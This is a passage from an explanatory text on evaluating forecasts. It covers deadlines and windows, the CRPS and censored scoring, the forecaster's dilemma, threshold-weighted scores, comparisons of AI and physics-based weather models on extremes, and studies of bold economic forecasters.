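Every question in the worked example has a deadline, but many public warnings don't. Nobody can ever prove an undated prediction of a crash wrong, and the longer a scorer waits, the more likely it is to come true by chance. If an event has the same chance $f$ of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is:

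$$1-(1-f)^T$$

An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 19% chance of happening within two years, 41% within five, 65% within ten and 88% within 20.

The credit for a hit should shrink as the period grows. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 80% and it happens. If the forecast was for the next year, when the consensus was 10%, the forecaster's lead in log score is ln 8 = 2.08. If it was for the next ten years, the consensus is 65% and the lead is only 0.21. The ten-year forecast isn't a minority call, because the gap is only 15 points. Someone who says "a recession is likely within ten years" may hold the same view as economists who give it 10% this year, even though the ten-year forecast sounds more alarming.

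People often misjudge how risk builds up over time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. Over a century this comes to 63.4%, but someone who adds up the annual risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. The researchers scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within five, ten and 25 years. If the risk stays constant, 10% over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later figures by less than a constant risk implies. They may have stayed too close to their first number, or they may have expected the risk to fall. A scorer therefore shouldn't calculate a ten-year forecast from someone's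 five-year forecast and hold them to it.

### Warnings and windows

One way to score a warning is to count it as correct only if the event follows within a fixed window. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching economic indicators, such as exports, that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis. An indicator that passes a threshold signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Kaminsky and colleagues set the thresholds to balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises.

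A scorer can treat a columnist's warnings in the same way, but the results depend heavily on the window. Suppose a country has one currency crisis, at the end of a ten-year period, and an indicator signals a crisis in ten of the 120 months before it. Two of the signals come in the last 12 months, six in the last 24 and all ten in the last 60.

| Window | Hits from ten signals | Hit rate | Hit rate of a signal every month | Ratio |
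|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 24 months | 6 | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 60 months | 10 | 100% | 50% | 2 |

Widening the window from one year to five raises the indicator's hit rate from 20% to 100% for the same signals, so a scorer who chose the window afterwards could make the indicator look poor or perfect. A wider window also raises the hit rate of someone who gives a warning every month. Compared with that person, the indicator does best with a two-year window, even though its hit rate is higher with a five-year one.

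All ten signals concern one crisis, so the perfect hit rate in the last row is based on a single event. With a 24-month window, the detection rate is 25% if the scorer counts months, because the indicator gave signals in six of the 24 months before the crisis, and 100% if the scorer counts crises, because it detected the only one. Both calculations are defensible, so a scorer should say which one they used.

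One common measure, which economists call the noise-to-signal ratio, avoids some of the trouble by dividing the false-alarm rate by the detection rate, with both counted in months. A useless indicator scores 1. With the 24-month window, the indicator gave four false alarms in the other 96 months, a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. Dividing that by its detection rate of 25% gives a ratio of about 0.17.

Later tests of the currency-crisis method had mixed results. Hali Edison built an extended version at the US Federal Reserve and reported in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, her later work confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries, but it gave many false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis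 would come. The timing is vague partly because a signal that means "within 24 months" doesn't distinguish a crisis next month from one almost two years away.

### How much credit a long lead time deserves

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. A longer lead time gives people more time to prepare, but a scorer who rewards lead time alone will rank constant alarmists first. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, someone who starts warning today and never stops will have an average lead time of about ten years. A forecaster who waits for real signs of trouble and warns 18 months ahead will score much worse.

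Counting false alarms corrects this. If the alarmist renews the warning every January and the event comes in the tenth year, the record contains nine false alarms and one hit. The false alarms matter because acting on each one costs money. In the earlier example, a company could spend £10,000 on a precaution that prevents a loss of £50,000. If it has to pay again each year and the event comes in the second year, it spends £20,000 to avoid the £50,000 loss. If the event comes in the fifth year, the company breaks even. If it comes in the eighth, the company has spent £80,000 and would have been better off ignoring the warning, even though it came true.

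Other precautions need a long lead time. A flood wall might take four years to build and cost little to maintain afterwards, so a warning one year ahead would be nearly useless, while one eight years ahead would be fine. A reasonable rule is to give credit for lead time only up to what the listener needs, and to count every false alarm. Bezemer's condition about timing set no such limit.

### Scoring a probability for every date

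A window turns a forecast about time into a yes/no question and discards much of the detail. If a forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, a scorer can use all of it. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, define it in a form equivalent to:

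$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \left(F(s)-H(s)\right)^2 ds$$

Here $F(s)$ is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time $s$, and $H(s)$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. At each date $s$, the squared difference $(F(s) - H(s))^2$ is the Brier score for the question "Will the event have happened by $s$?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible deadline, so it is measured in units of time. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

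If a forecaster names a single date with complete certainty, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 on that date. The gap is 1 between the stated date and the real one, and 0 everywhere else. The CRPS therefore equals the absolute error, so a forecast that misses by four years scores 4, whether early or late.

Now take two invented forecasters who expect the same event. Both think that its chance of happening in the next month, if it hasn't happened yet, never changes. This gives an exponential distribution of waiting times. The early forecaster's median is three years and the late forecaster's is 20. For an exponential forecast with median $m$ and an event at time $t$, the integral works out as:

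$$\text{CRPS} = t + \frac{2m}{\ln 2}\,2^{-t/m} - \frac{3m}{2\ln 2}$$

If the event comes after eight years, the early forecaster scores about 2.9 years and the late forecaster 8.5. Nearly all of the early forecaster's penalty (2.8 years) comes from the dates before the event, when the forecaster thinks it has probably already happened. Nearly all of the late forecaster's penalty (8.3 years) comes from the dates after the event, when the forecaster still gives a large chance that it hasn't happened. Their median dates missed by five and 12 years, so both forecasters scored better than they would have by stating those dates as certainties.

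The two forecasters tie if the event comes at about 12.6 years, a little later than the midpoint between their medians (11.5 years). The CRPS therefore penalizes early and late errors fairly evenly here.

The log score gives a different answer. For an exact date, it uses the forecast's probability density, the probability per year at that moment. At eight years this is 0.036 for the early forecaster and 0.026 for the late one, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The densities are equal at about 9.7 years. If the event comes at 11 years, the early forecaster scores better on CRPS and the late forecaster scores better on log score. The two scores disagree because the CRPS rewards probability placed near the right date, while the log score depends only on the density at that date.

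Many forecasters give only one date, and the right score depends on whether that date is their mean, median or most likely date. Taggart and colleagues explain that absolute error suits a median but not a mean. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products and had five imaginary forecasters predict when each would fail. One knew the correct probabilities given the available information, and another had the same information but expected failures too soon. When their means were scored by absolute error, the forecaster who expected failures too soon did better, with an average error of 0.706 months against 0.729. Scoring their medians instead correctly ranked the other forecaster higher. If a forecaster gives the single most likely date, no score reliably rewards an honest answer.

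### When the event hasn't happened yet

A forecast is censored if the event hasn't happened yet, because the scorer knows only that it hasn't happened by now. Waiting for the outcome could take decades, but the forecast can be scored now because it already gives a probability that the event would not have happened by this date. The log score uses that probability.

| What has happened | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | The evidence favours |
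|---|---|---|---|
| No event after six years | 25% | 81% | Late, by 3.25 to 1 |
| Event at exactly eight years | 0.036 per year | 0.026 per year | Early, by about 1.4 to 1 |

After six years without the event, someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters should put about 76% on the late one, which is odds of about 3.25 to 1. If the event then comes at eight years, the figure falls to about 42%, because the early forecast, given six years without the event, made an arrival at eight years 4.5 times as likely as the late one did. Dividing 4.5 by 3.25 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of the early forecaster. Those odds already include the six quiet years, so counting them again would be a mistake.

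Much of the theory comes from medical research, where the same problem arises when a study ends before all the patients have died or relapsed. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method. The scorer first cuts off the forecast in the same way as the observation, then applies an ordinary proper score to what is left. This gives the rule in the table for the log score, and it also produces censored versions of the Brier score and the CRPS.

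Scoring gets harder when the cut-off varies from case to case, for instance when patients leave a study at different times. Once a patient has relapsed, nobody knows when they would have left. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes a standard approach, which reweights the cases by the probability of being cut off, or censored. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, Yanagisawa (2023) extended four well-known scores to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. Jonkers and colleagues point out that the weights in these scores have to come from the true distribution of event times, which nobody knows in practice. If a scorer calculates the weights from the forecast, the forecaster can influence them. Jonkers and colleagues found in experiments that such scores sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution. They therefore average the score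 over the possible cut-off dates, using the same distribution of dates for every forecaster.

Public forecasts are usually simpler, because the cut-off is the day the scorer calculates the score. For a fixed cut-off, Taggart and colleagues stop the CRPS integral on that date. After six years without the event, the early forecaster has a score of 1.54 and the late forecaster 0.07. Taggart's team tested this approach on seven-day river forecasts in Australia. In more than 81% of 665 forecast runs, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the week. A scorer who left out those runs would have lost most of the evidence. With them included, the scores were enough to show that one forecasting system beat another, with averages of 3.3 and 3.7 hours.

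Leaving out events that haven't happened also favours forecasters who expect things too soon. In the simulation of product lifetimes, about 21% of the products had failed after four months. When only those failures were scored, the forecaster who always expected failures too early beat the one with the correct probabilities, 0.237 to 0.315 (lower is better). When every product was included and the cut-off was six months, the forecaster with the correct probabilities won, 0.232 to 0.275.

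Another shortcut, the survival-CRPS, uses the full CRPS for events that have happened and the cut-off version for the rest. Researchers have used it, but it isn't proper. Probability placed long after the cut-off adds to the penalty if the event happens before the cut-off, but earns no extra credit for being late if it doesn't. A forecaster can therefore improve their expected score by moving that probability to immediately after the cut-off, even if they don't believe the event will come then.

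The cut-off can also decide who wins. If the event comes at eight years and the cut-off was fixed at ten, the late forecaster wins by 1.2 to 2.8, where lower is better. Without a cut-off, the early forecaster wins by 2.9 to 8.5. The ranking changes in the early forecaster's favour at a cut-off of about 14 years. The late forecaster wins at ten years because they were right to doubt the event for eight of those years and wrong for only two, and most of the penalty for expecting it decades later lies beyond the cut-off. A ten-year cut-off suits someone whose decisions all fall within ten years, but it would be unfair to choose it after seeing the date of the event.

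A cut-off keeps the CRPS penalty finite when a forecaster gives some chance that the event will never happen. Suppose that chance is 10%, and the event happens. The gap between forecast and outcome never falls below 10 points, so under the full CRPS the penalty grows forever. The scorer can also judge a stated median with a cut-off, by counting any median beyond the cut-off as if it fell on the cut-off. This doesn't work for a stated mean, because the mean depends on how far the distribution stretches after the cut-off, and the scorer has no evidence about that yet.

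### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters rightly change their minds, so a scorer has to choose which forecast to score. The last one before the event is a poor choice because almost everyone may have seen the event coming by then. Scoring the first one is a fair test of foresight but doesn't reward learning. Averaging the scores over time measures how well someone would have done by following the forecaster throughout.

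Suppose that at the start of every year, the early forecaster predicts the event "about three years from now" and the late forecaster predicts it "about 20 years from now". Their forecasts are consistent from year to year, because with an exponential distribution the expected remaining wait stays the same however long one has already waited. The event comes at the end of the eighth year.

| Forecaster | CRPS of first forecast | Average CRPS of eight forecasts |
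|---|---|---|
| Early throughout | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Late throughout | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Late, but adopts the early view after five years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Averaging helps the early forecaster because "three years from now" becomes more accurate as the event approaches, while the late forecaster's "20 years from now" becomes less accurate. If the event had taken 30 years, the averages would have been 10.1 for the early forecaster and 7.5 for the late one. The person who switched after five years gets some credit for switching, but the years before still count against them. As with Good Judgment Open, a scorer who combines several questions should fix each year's weight in advance.

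Repeated yes/no calls need care too. Imagine someone who says every January that there is a 90% chance of a crash this year. The crash comes in the eighth year. The probability that this person gave to the whole sequence is seven misses at 10% each followed by a hit at 90%:

$$0.1^7 \times 0.9 = 0.00000009$$

Someone who said 10% every year gave the same sequence a probability of $0.9^7 \times 0.1$, or about 4.8%. Each annual forecast covers a different year, so the scorer can add up the log scores without counting anything twice. The total is −3.0 for this forecaster and −16.2 for the one who raised seven false alarms, whose final hit does little to offset the penalty for them.

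This isn't true of overlapping forecasts. If a forecaster says every January that a crash will come "within five years", and one comes in the eighth year, the first three calls fail and the next five succeed, which gives a hit rate of 63% from a single crash. A scorer could score the first call, ignore later ones until its five years are up, and then score the next call the same way. Another option is to report the number of separate events beside the hit rate.

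### "I was only early"

When a forecast's deadline passes without the predicted event, the forecaster will often say that the forecast was right apart from the timing. CXO Advisory's summary of Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement lists "off on timing", "close call" and "bad luck" among the defences experts use to justify the thinking behind bad forecasts. The experts who use the timing defence are a selected group, because those whose forecasts came true on time by luck have no reason to mention timing. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs after a failure with how much they should have changed them under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Blaming the timing can let experts avoid changing their beliefs at all.

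The defence in effect replaces the original forecast with an easier one. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster says it will happen within two years, but it happens in the eighth. The original forecast had a 19% chance of coming true by luck, while the revised forecast, that the event would happen within eight years, had a 57% chance. The scorer should mark the original as a miss and treat the revised forecast as weak evidence of skill at best.

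The defence is more reasonable if the original forecast gave a late arrival a reasonable probability. The early forecaster in the example above gave a 16% chance that the event would take more than eight years. Someone who had given 99% to the first two years would have a weaker defence. But a forecaster who stated a full distribution hardly needs the defence, because the CRPS already gives partial credit for being close.

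Asking for probabilities at several deadlines does much the same. Tetlock and colleagues had asked in 1997 how likely North Korea was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within five, ten and 25 years. It held its first test in 2006, so the answers were no, yes and yes. These three forecasts are invented, but they show how the scoring works:

| View in 1997 | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Average Brier score |
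|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen soon | 80% | 90% | 95% | 0.22 |
| It will take a while | 20% | 60% | 90% | 0.07 |
| It probably won't happen | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0.48 |

The person who expected a test soon can fairly claim to have been only early, and did much better than the person who doubted it would happen. But the person who also got the timing right did better still. The doubter would have ranked first on a single five-year question, and the person who expected a test soon would have ranked first on a single 25-year question.

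Sometimes the dispute is about when the event took place. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but the researchers didn't count it as a declared nuclear power until its tests of 1998. They also tried counting it as one in the five years after 1988. The average Brier scores for five-year forecasts didn't change, at 0.02 for experts on nuclear proliferation and 0.03 for everyone else. They tested a "close call" too, by treating Iran as if it had acquired the bomb in 2008, and the experts' advantage grew slightly. This is a good way to handle excuses about timing or close calls, because it applies the change to every forecaster, including those it hurts. A sceptic who said "not for 20 years" about something that happened in eight should get the same treatment as a believer who said "within two".

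A forecaster who claims to have been "only early" when the event still hasn't happened is making a new forecast, and the scorer should enter it with its own date and probability. Meanwhile, the evidence against the original forecast grows each year. After 12 years without the event, the early forecaster's probability of "not yet" would be 6% and the late forecaster's 66%, so the evidence would favour the late forecaster by about 11 to 1. The event could still happen in the thirteenth year, so it is worth asking forecasters at the start how long they would wait before admitting they were wrong.

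## Why judging only after dramatic events misleads

People mostly check forecasts after something dramatic has happened, which leaves out the false alarms.

The worked example shows how much this matters. This table gives each forecaster's average Brier score on all 100 questions, on the ten events that happened and on the other 90:

| Forecaster | All 100 questions | The 10 events that happened | The 90 that didn't |
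|---|---|---|---|
| Selective forecaster | 0.0675 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Consensus | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 0.1175 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Constant alarmist | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who looks only at the ten events will rank the constant alarmist first and the selective forecaster third. Looking only at the other 90 questions is just as misleading, because it ranks the consensus first and would give a perfect score to anyone who said nothing would ever happen.

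A correct call can even make it less likely that a commentator is the better forecaster. Suppose a listener thinks a commentator is equally likely to be the selective forecaster or the constant alarmist. The alarmist calls every event and the selective forecaster calls 80% of them, so after one called event the chance that the commentator is the selective forecaster falls from 50% to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. After three, it is 34%, if the events are independent. But a single non-event that the commentator didn't call rules out the alarmist. The selective forecaster was silent on 78 of the 90 non-events, so if the commentator is the selective forecaster, checking one non-event at random has an 87% chance of showing it.

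A hit does help distinguish a selective forecaster from some other kinds. Someone who called 20 of the 100 events at random would have had only a 20% chance of calling any given one, so a hit is four times as likely from the selective forecaster as from the random guesser. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often the person makes calls, which can't be determined from the events that happened alone.

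### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and an honest forecaster has to choose between making accurate forecasts and getting good evaluations.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know in advance and a part that nobody can. The outcomes average zero and have a variance of 1, two-thirds of which is unpredictable. The perfect forecaster states the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster always says zero, and the extremist adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time. These are their mean squared errors:

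| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes, which are high partly because their unpredictable part happened to be high. These outcomes average about 2.1, of which only a third was predictable. The perfect forecaster used all the available information, so its forecasts for them average 0.7, which is 1.4 too low and makes it look timid. The extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high.

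The reversal disappears when outcomes are mostly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most of the extremes. The reversal is a danger in fields where even the best forecasts are weak, and Lerch and colleagues suggest economics and seismology as examples. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced them to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

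### Sorting by forecast and sorting by outcome

A scorer can safely group forecasts by what the forecaster said, as a reliability table does, because each stated probability promises a particular frequency.

Grouping forecasts by outcome has no such standard. The selective forecaster's probabilities average 32.5% for the ten events that happened and 7.5% for the 90 that didn't. Every probability was correct, but a critic could still complain that the forecaster gave the average disaster less than a one-in-three chance. Only someone with perfect foresight, or someone who always says 100%, would average 100% on the events that happened.

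*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes the same point about supermarket sales. If a shop predicts average sales of five for a group of items, they should average five. But the items that sold none on a given day will all look over-forecast, because forecasts can't be negative, and the best sellers will tend to look under-forecast. The right forecast for an outcome also depends on the setting. Selling ten luxury cars would probably be a small dealer's best day in a decade, but a supermarket that sold only ten bottles of orange juice would have had a disappointing day.

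The detection rate also groups by outcome, so it needs the false-alarm rate beside it, as in the Peirce score.

Giving dramatic events more weight has a milder version of the same effect as ignoring everything else. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper, along with a formula for the best exaggeration. For a yes/no question, suppose an event that happens counts $w$ times as much as one that doesn't. A forecaster who believes $p$ then gets the best expected Brier score by stating:

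$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance does best to say 50% if readers give the forecast nine times as much attention when the event happens as when it doesn't, and 90% if they give it 81 times as much. If readers ignore non-events completely, the best answer is 100%.

Choosing cases by forecast can also go wrong when the aim is to compare two forecasters. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether system B predicts heavy rain better than system A. B's developers see A's forecast before issuing their own. The agency could choose the hours to score in several ways:

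| Hours scored | How a developer could exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm of rain fell | B forecasts the average for hours with heavy rain, even when heavy rain is unlikely |
| Either system forecast at least 20 mm | B raises its forecast to 20 mm whenever it expects that to beat A's forecast |
| Either forecast or the rainfall reached 20 mm | B does the same, and otherwise says 19.9 mm in case heavy rain falls |
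| A forecast at least 20 mm | B can't exploit this, but A can keep every forecast below 20 mm and avoid the contest |

Minority calls have the same weakness, because whether a forecast counts as one depends on the probability the forecaster states. Someone who believes 35% when the consensus is 10% can say 29%, which is within the 20-point margin and so doesn't count as a minority call. A scorer who publishes a hit rate for minority calls should therefore publish a score for all the questions alongside it.

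### Weighting the thresholds instead of the outcomes

A scorer may still care more about crashes than about ordinary years. The threshold-weighted CRPS allows for this without inviting exaggeration, and *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes it as the most widely used score of its kind. The section on timing used the CRPS with dates as thresholds, but they can equally be millimetres of rain or percentage falls in share prices. The weighted version multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight:

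$$\text{twCRPS} = \int w(z)\left(F(z)-H(z)\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F$ and $H$ are defined as before, but for the size of the outcome instead of its date. To focus on extremes, the scorer sets $w(z)$ to 1 above some level and 0 below it. The scorer has to choose that level in advance and score every case, including those without an extreme outcome.

Suppose two people forecast how far share prices will fall each year, and the scorer cares only about falls of more than 20%. To keep the sums short, this invented example uses three thresholds instead of a continuous range:

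| | Moderate forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall over 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a fall over 30% | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of a fall over 40% | 1% | 50% |
| Total Brier score in a calm year | 0.01 | 1.55 |
| Total Brier score in a year with a 35% fall | 1.71 | 0.35 |

The alarmist wins easily in the year of the crash. But if a 35% fall comes one year in ten and the other years are calm, the moderate forecaster averages 0.18 and the alarmist 1.43. The score doesn't measure whether either forecaster could tell a 5% fall from a 10% one, but it does count the crashes the alarmist predicted that didn't happen.

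In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the forecasters also gave full probability distributions. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist again had the best ordinary CRPS, 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster (lower is better). On all outcomes, the threshold-weighted score was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

The weighted score can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only below the chosen level, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) combines weighted and unweighted scores. The worked example doesn't need a weighted score. Each of its 100 questions is about a dramatic event, so scoring all of them is enough.

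### Extreme forecasts that are single numbers

Many forecasters give one number instead of a distribution. Lerch's team saw no obvious remedy for them, and Taggart, who works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, set out to supply one. He splits the squared error into two scores, one for the range below a threshold $a$ and one for the range above it. The upper score for a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ is:

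| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both above $a$ | $(x-y)^2$ |
| Only the outcome above $a$ (a miss) | $(y-a)^2$ |
| Only the forecast above $a$ (a false alarm) | $(x-a)^2 + 2(x-a)(a-y)$ |
| Neither above $a$ | 0 |

With a threshold of 20 mm, forecasting 15 mm when 25 mm falls brings a penalty of 25 points, while forecasting 25 mm when 15 mm falls brings a penalty of 75. These unequal penalties encourage forecasters to report their true mean, if that is what the scorer has asked for. Suppose there is a 60% chance of 25 mm and a 40% chance of 15 mm, so the mean is 21 mm. Forecasting 21 mm has an expected penalty of 14, compared with 15 for any forecast up to 20 mm and 30 for a forecast of 25 mm.

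Taggart shows that the score also has a practical meaning for users who each act when the forecast passes a level of their own. A user regrets relying on the forecast if the forecast and the outcome were on opposite sides of that level. The upper score is proportional to the average regret of users whose levels lie above the threshold.

He tested the split on 10,000 simulated outcomes. Two systems had nearly the same mean squared error, 4.14 and 4.02, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But above a threshold of 10, the first system's error was 3.53 and the second's was 1.36, while below it the first's was 0.61 and the second's was 2.65. Someone with access to both should use the first when both forecasts are low and the second when both are high.

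### Forecasts of US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues also looked for the dilemma in real data. They compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation for each quarter from the start of 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest predicted each figure from its own past values. A more flexible version let the relationship and the size of typical errors change over time. The other two extended these models by adding unemployment and interest rates and predicting all four variables jointly.

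Across all quarters, the flexible single-variable model was best for both growth and inflation, at one and four quarters ahead, under both the CRPS and the log score. The researchers then kept only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. For growth, the simplest model came first in all four comparisons, possibly because its generally wider ranges put more probability on extreme results. The paper says the simplest model also won for inflation, but in its own figures, the simple joint model came first in three of the four comparisons.

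On the restricted scores, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. When the researchers instead used the threshold-weighted CRPS on every quarter, the flexible model was best or joint best nearly everywhere, and forecasts for the current quarter were again better than those for a year ahead. But the evidence for differences between the models was generally weaker than with the ordinary CRPS.

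### A dispute about weather records

The same choice affects a current argument about whether AI can forecast extreme weather. A 2026 paper in *Science Advances* by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues concluded that physics-based models beat AI models at predicting record heat, cold and wind, but it scored the forecasts only where a record had occurred. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a leading European physics-based model and got the same result when it scored only the records. When it applied Taggart's score to all the cases, the AI models did better at longer lead times.

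The physics-based model predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 62% fewer. The physics-based model missed 47% of the records that occurred, against Aurora's 73%, but 65% of the records it predicted didn't occur, against 29% of Aurora's. Biegert and colleagues found that the models had similar discrimination and differed mainly in calibration, much like the selective and the overconfident forecaster.

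This doesn't show that the AI models are better for every purpose. Taggart's score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and it suits models trained to minimise squared error, as AI weather models often are. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes correcting each model's calibration before applying a threshold-weighted score, but the score then measures only what the model could achieve after correction. A better test uses models that produce probabilities directly. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested such models on extreme heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) and found that they outperformed the numerical models in every region and at every lead time studied, including on records.

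### Whether weighting helps

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores are often worth using, even when they are proper. They rely on a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test for identifying it compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to all the data. The unweighted log score makes the same comparison. A score that ignores ordinary outcomes discards some of that evidence. In simulations with a threshold far out in the tail, the unweighted log score identified the true distribution much more often than the weighted scores did.

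Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that weighting helps when a forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere. They compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns and found no significant difference overall, but one was significantly better at predicting losses and the other at predicting gains. A risk manager who cares only about losses should choose the first. For this purpose they recommend the censored likelihood score, which works like the log score when the outcome falls inside the region of interest. When the outcome falls outside, the score uses only the total probability the forecaster gave to that happening.

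For most public commentators, the unweighted log score on all the questions seems the better default, because their records are short and the scorer needs all the evidence. Even a complete record can mislead if it contains no extreme events. In another simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecast understated how common extreme outcomes were, yet the weighted scores increasingly favoured it as the threshold rose. When no outcome passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to passing it gets the best score. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and someone who said 0% every year will then score slightly better than someone who correctly said 1%.

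## What studies of bold forecasters found

Lerch and colleagues used simulated forecasters to show that the worst of them can look like the best after an extreme outcome. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found much the same among real economists and concluded that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Some studies of company analysts, however, have found that bold forecasts are more accurate than cautious ones. Both findings can be right because people reach unusual opinions in different ways.

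### How overreaction produces correct calls

Denrell and Fang began with a model of how people turn evidence into forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, an account from Fang's university, NYU Stern, explains that people who trust their intuition or overreact to signals predict extremes more often. Most of these predictions fail, but these people make so many that they also predict more extreme outcomes correctly.

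An invented example shows how this works. Two economists each forecast the same 1,000 quarters, and inflation surges in 100 of them. Both see the same evidence beforehand:

| Evidence of a surge | Quarters | Surges that followed | Chance of a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Weak | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| None | 800 | 48 | 6% |

The careful economist predicts a surge only when the evidence is strong. The overreactor predicts one whenever there is any evidence at all.

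| | Careful economist | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Surges predicted | 20 | 200 |
| Correct predictions of a surge | 16 | 52 |
| False alarms | 4 | 148 |
| Surges missed | 84 | 48 |
| Quarters wrong in total | 88 | 196 |

The overreactor correctly predicts more than three times as many surges as the careful economist, but is wrong more than twice as often overall. If a listener initially thinks an economist is equally likely to be either type, one correct prediction of a surge lowers the chance that the economist is the careful type from 50% to 16/68, or about 24%.

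A listener should think better of economists when their bold predictions come true. Making the prediction lowers the chance to 20/220, or 9%. If the surge then arrives, the chance rises to 24%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 3%. A correct bold prediction is a bad sign only when the economist is compared with one who predicted nothing unusual that quarter, for whom the chance would be 55%.

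The model depends on people overreacting to weak evidence, and other research suggests that they do. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people inferred too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. They explain this by arguing that people know which way to change their minds but not how far. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023) also expect overreaction when signals are noisy and the situation is complex, and underreaction when signals are precise and the situation is simple.

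Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments, and the results agreed with their model. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their hits. Warwick Business School, then his employer, quotes him as saying that the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind standing out. A lucky guess in a laboratory doesn't lead to a television career, so rewards of that kind can't explain the whole pattern.

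### The *Wall Street Journal* survey

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Denrell and Fang used forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists, covering July 2002 to July 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, then checked how often each economist had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was also extreme.

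In *That guy who called the big one?*, a *Boston Globe* article about the study, Keohane (2011) reported that economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records in general. The analyst with the largest number and the highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". Denrell said in his interview that this analyst had correctly predicted six unusual outcomes, but that his forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other economists. In the worked example, the constant alarmist likewise has the most correct calls and the worst Brier score.

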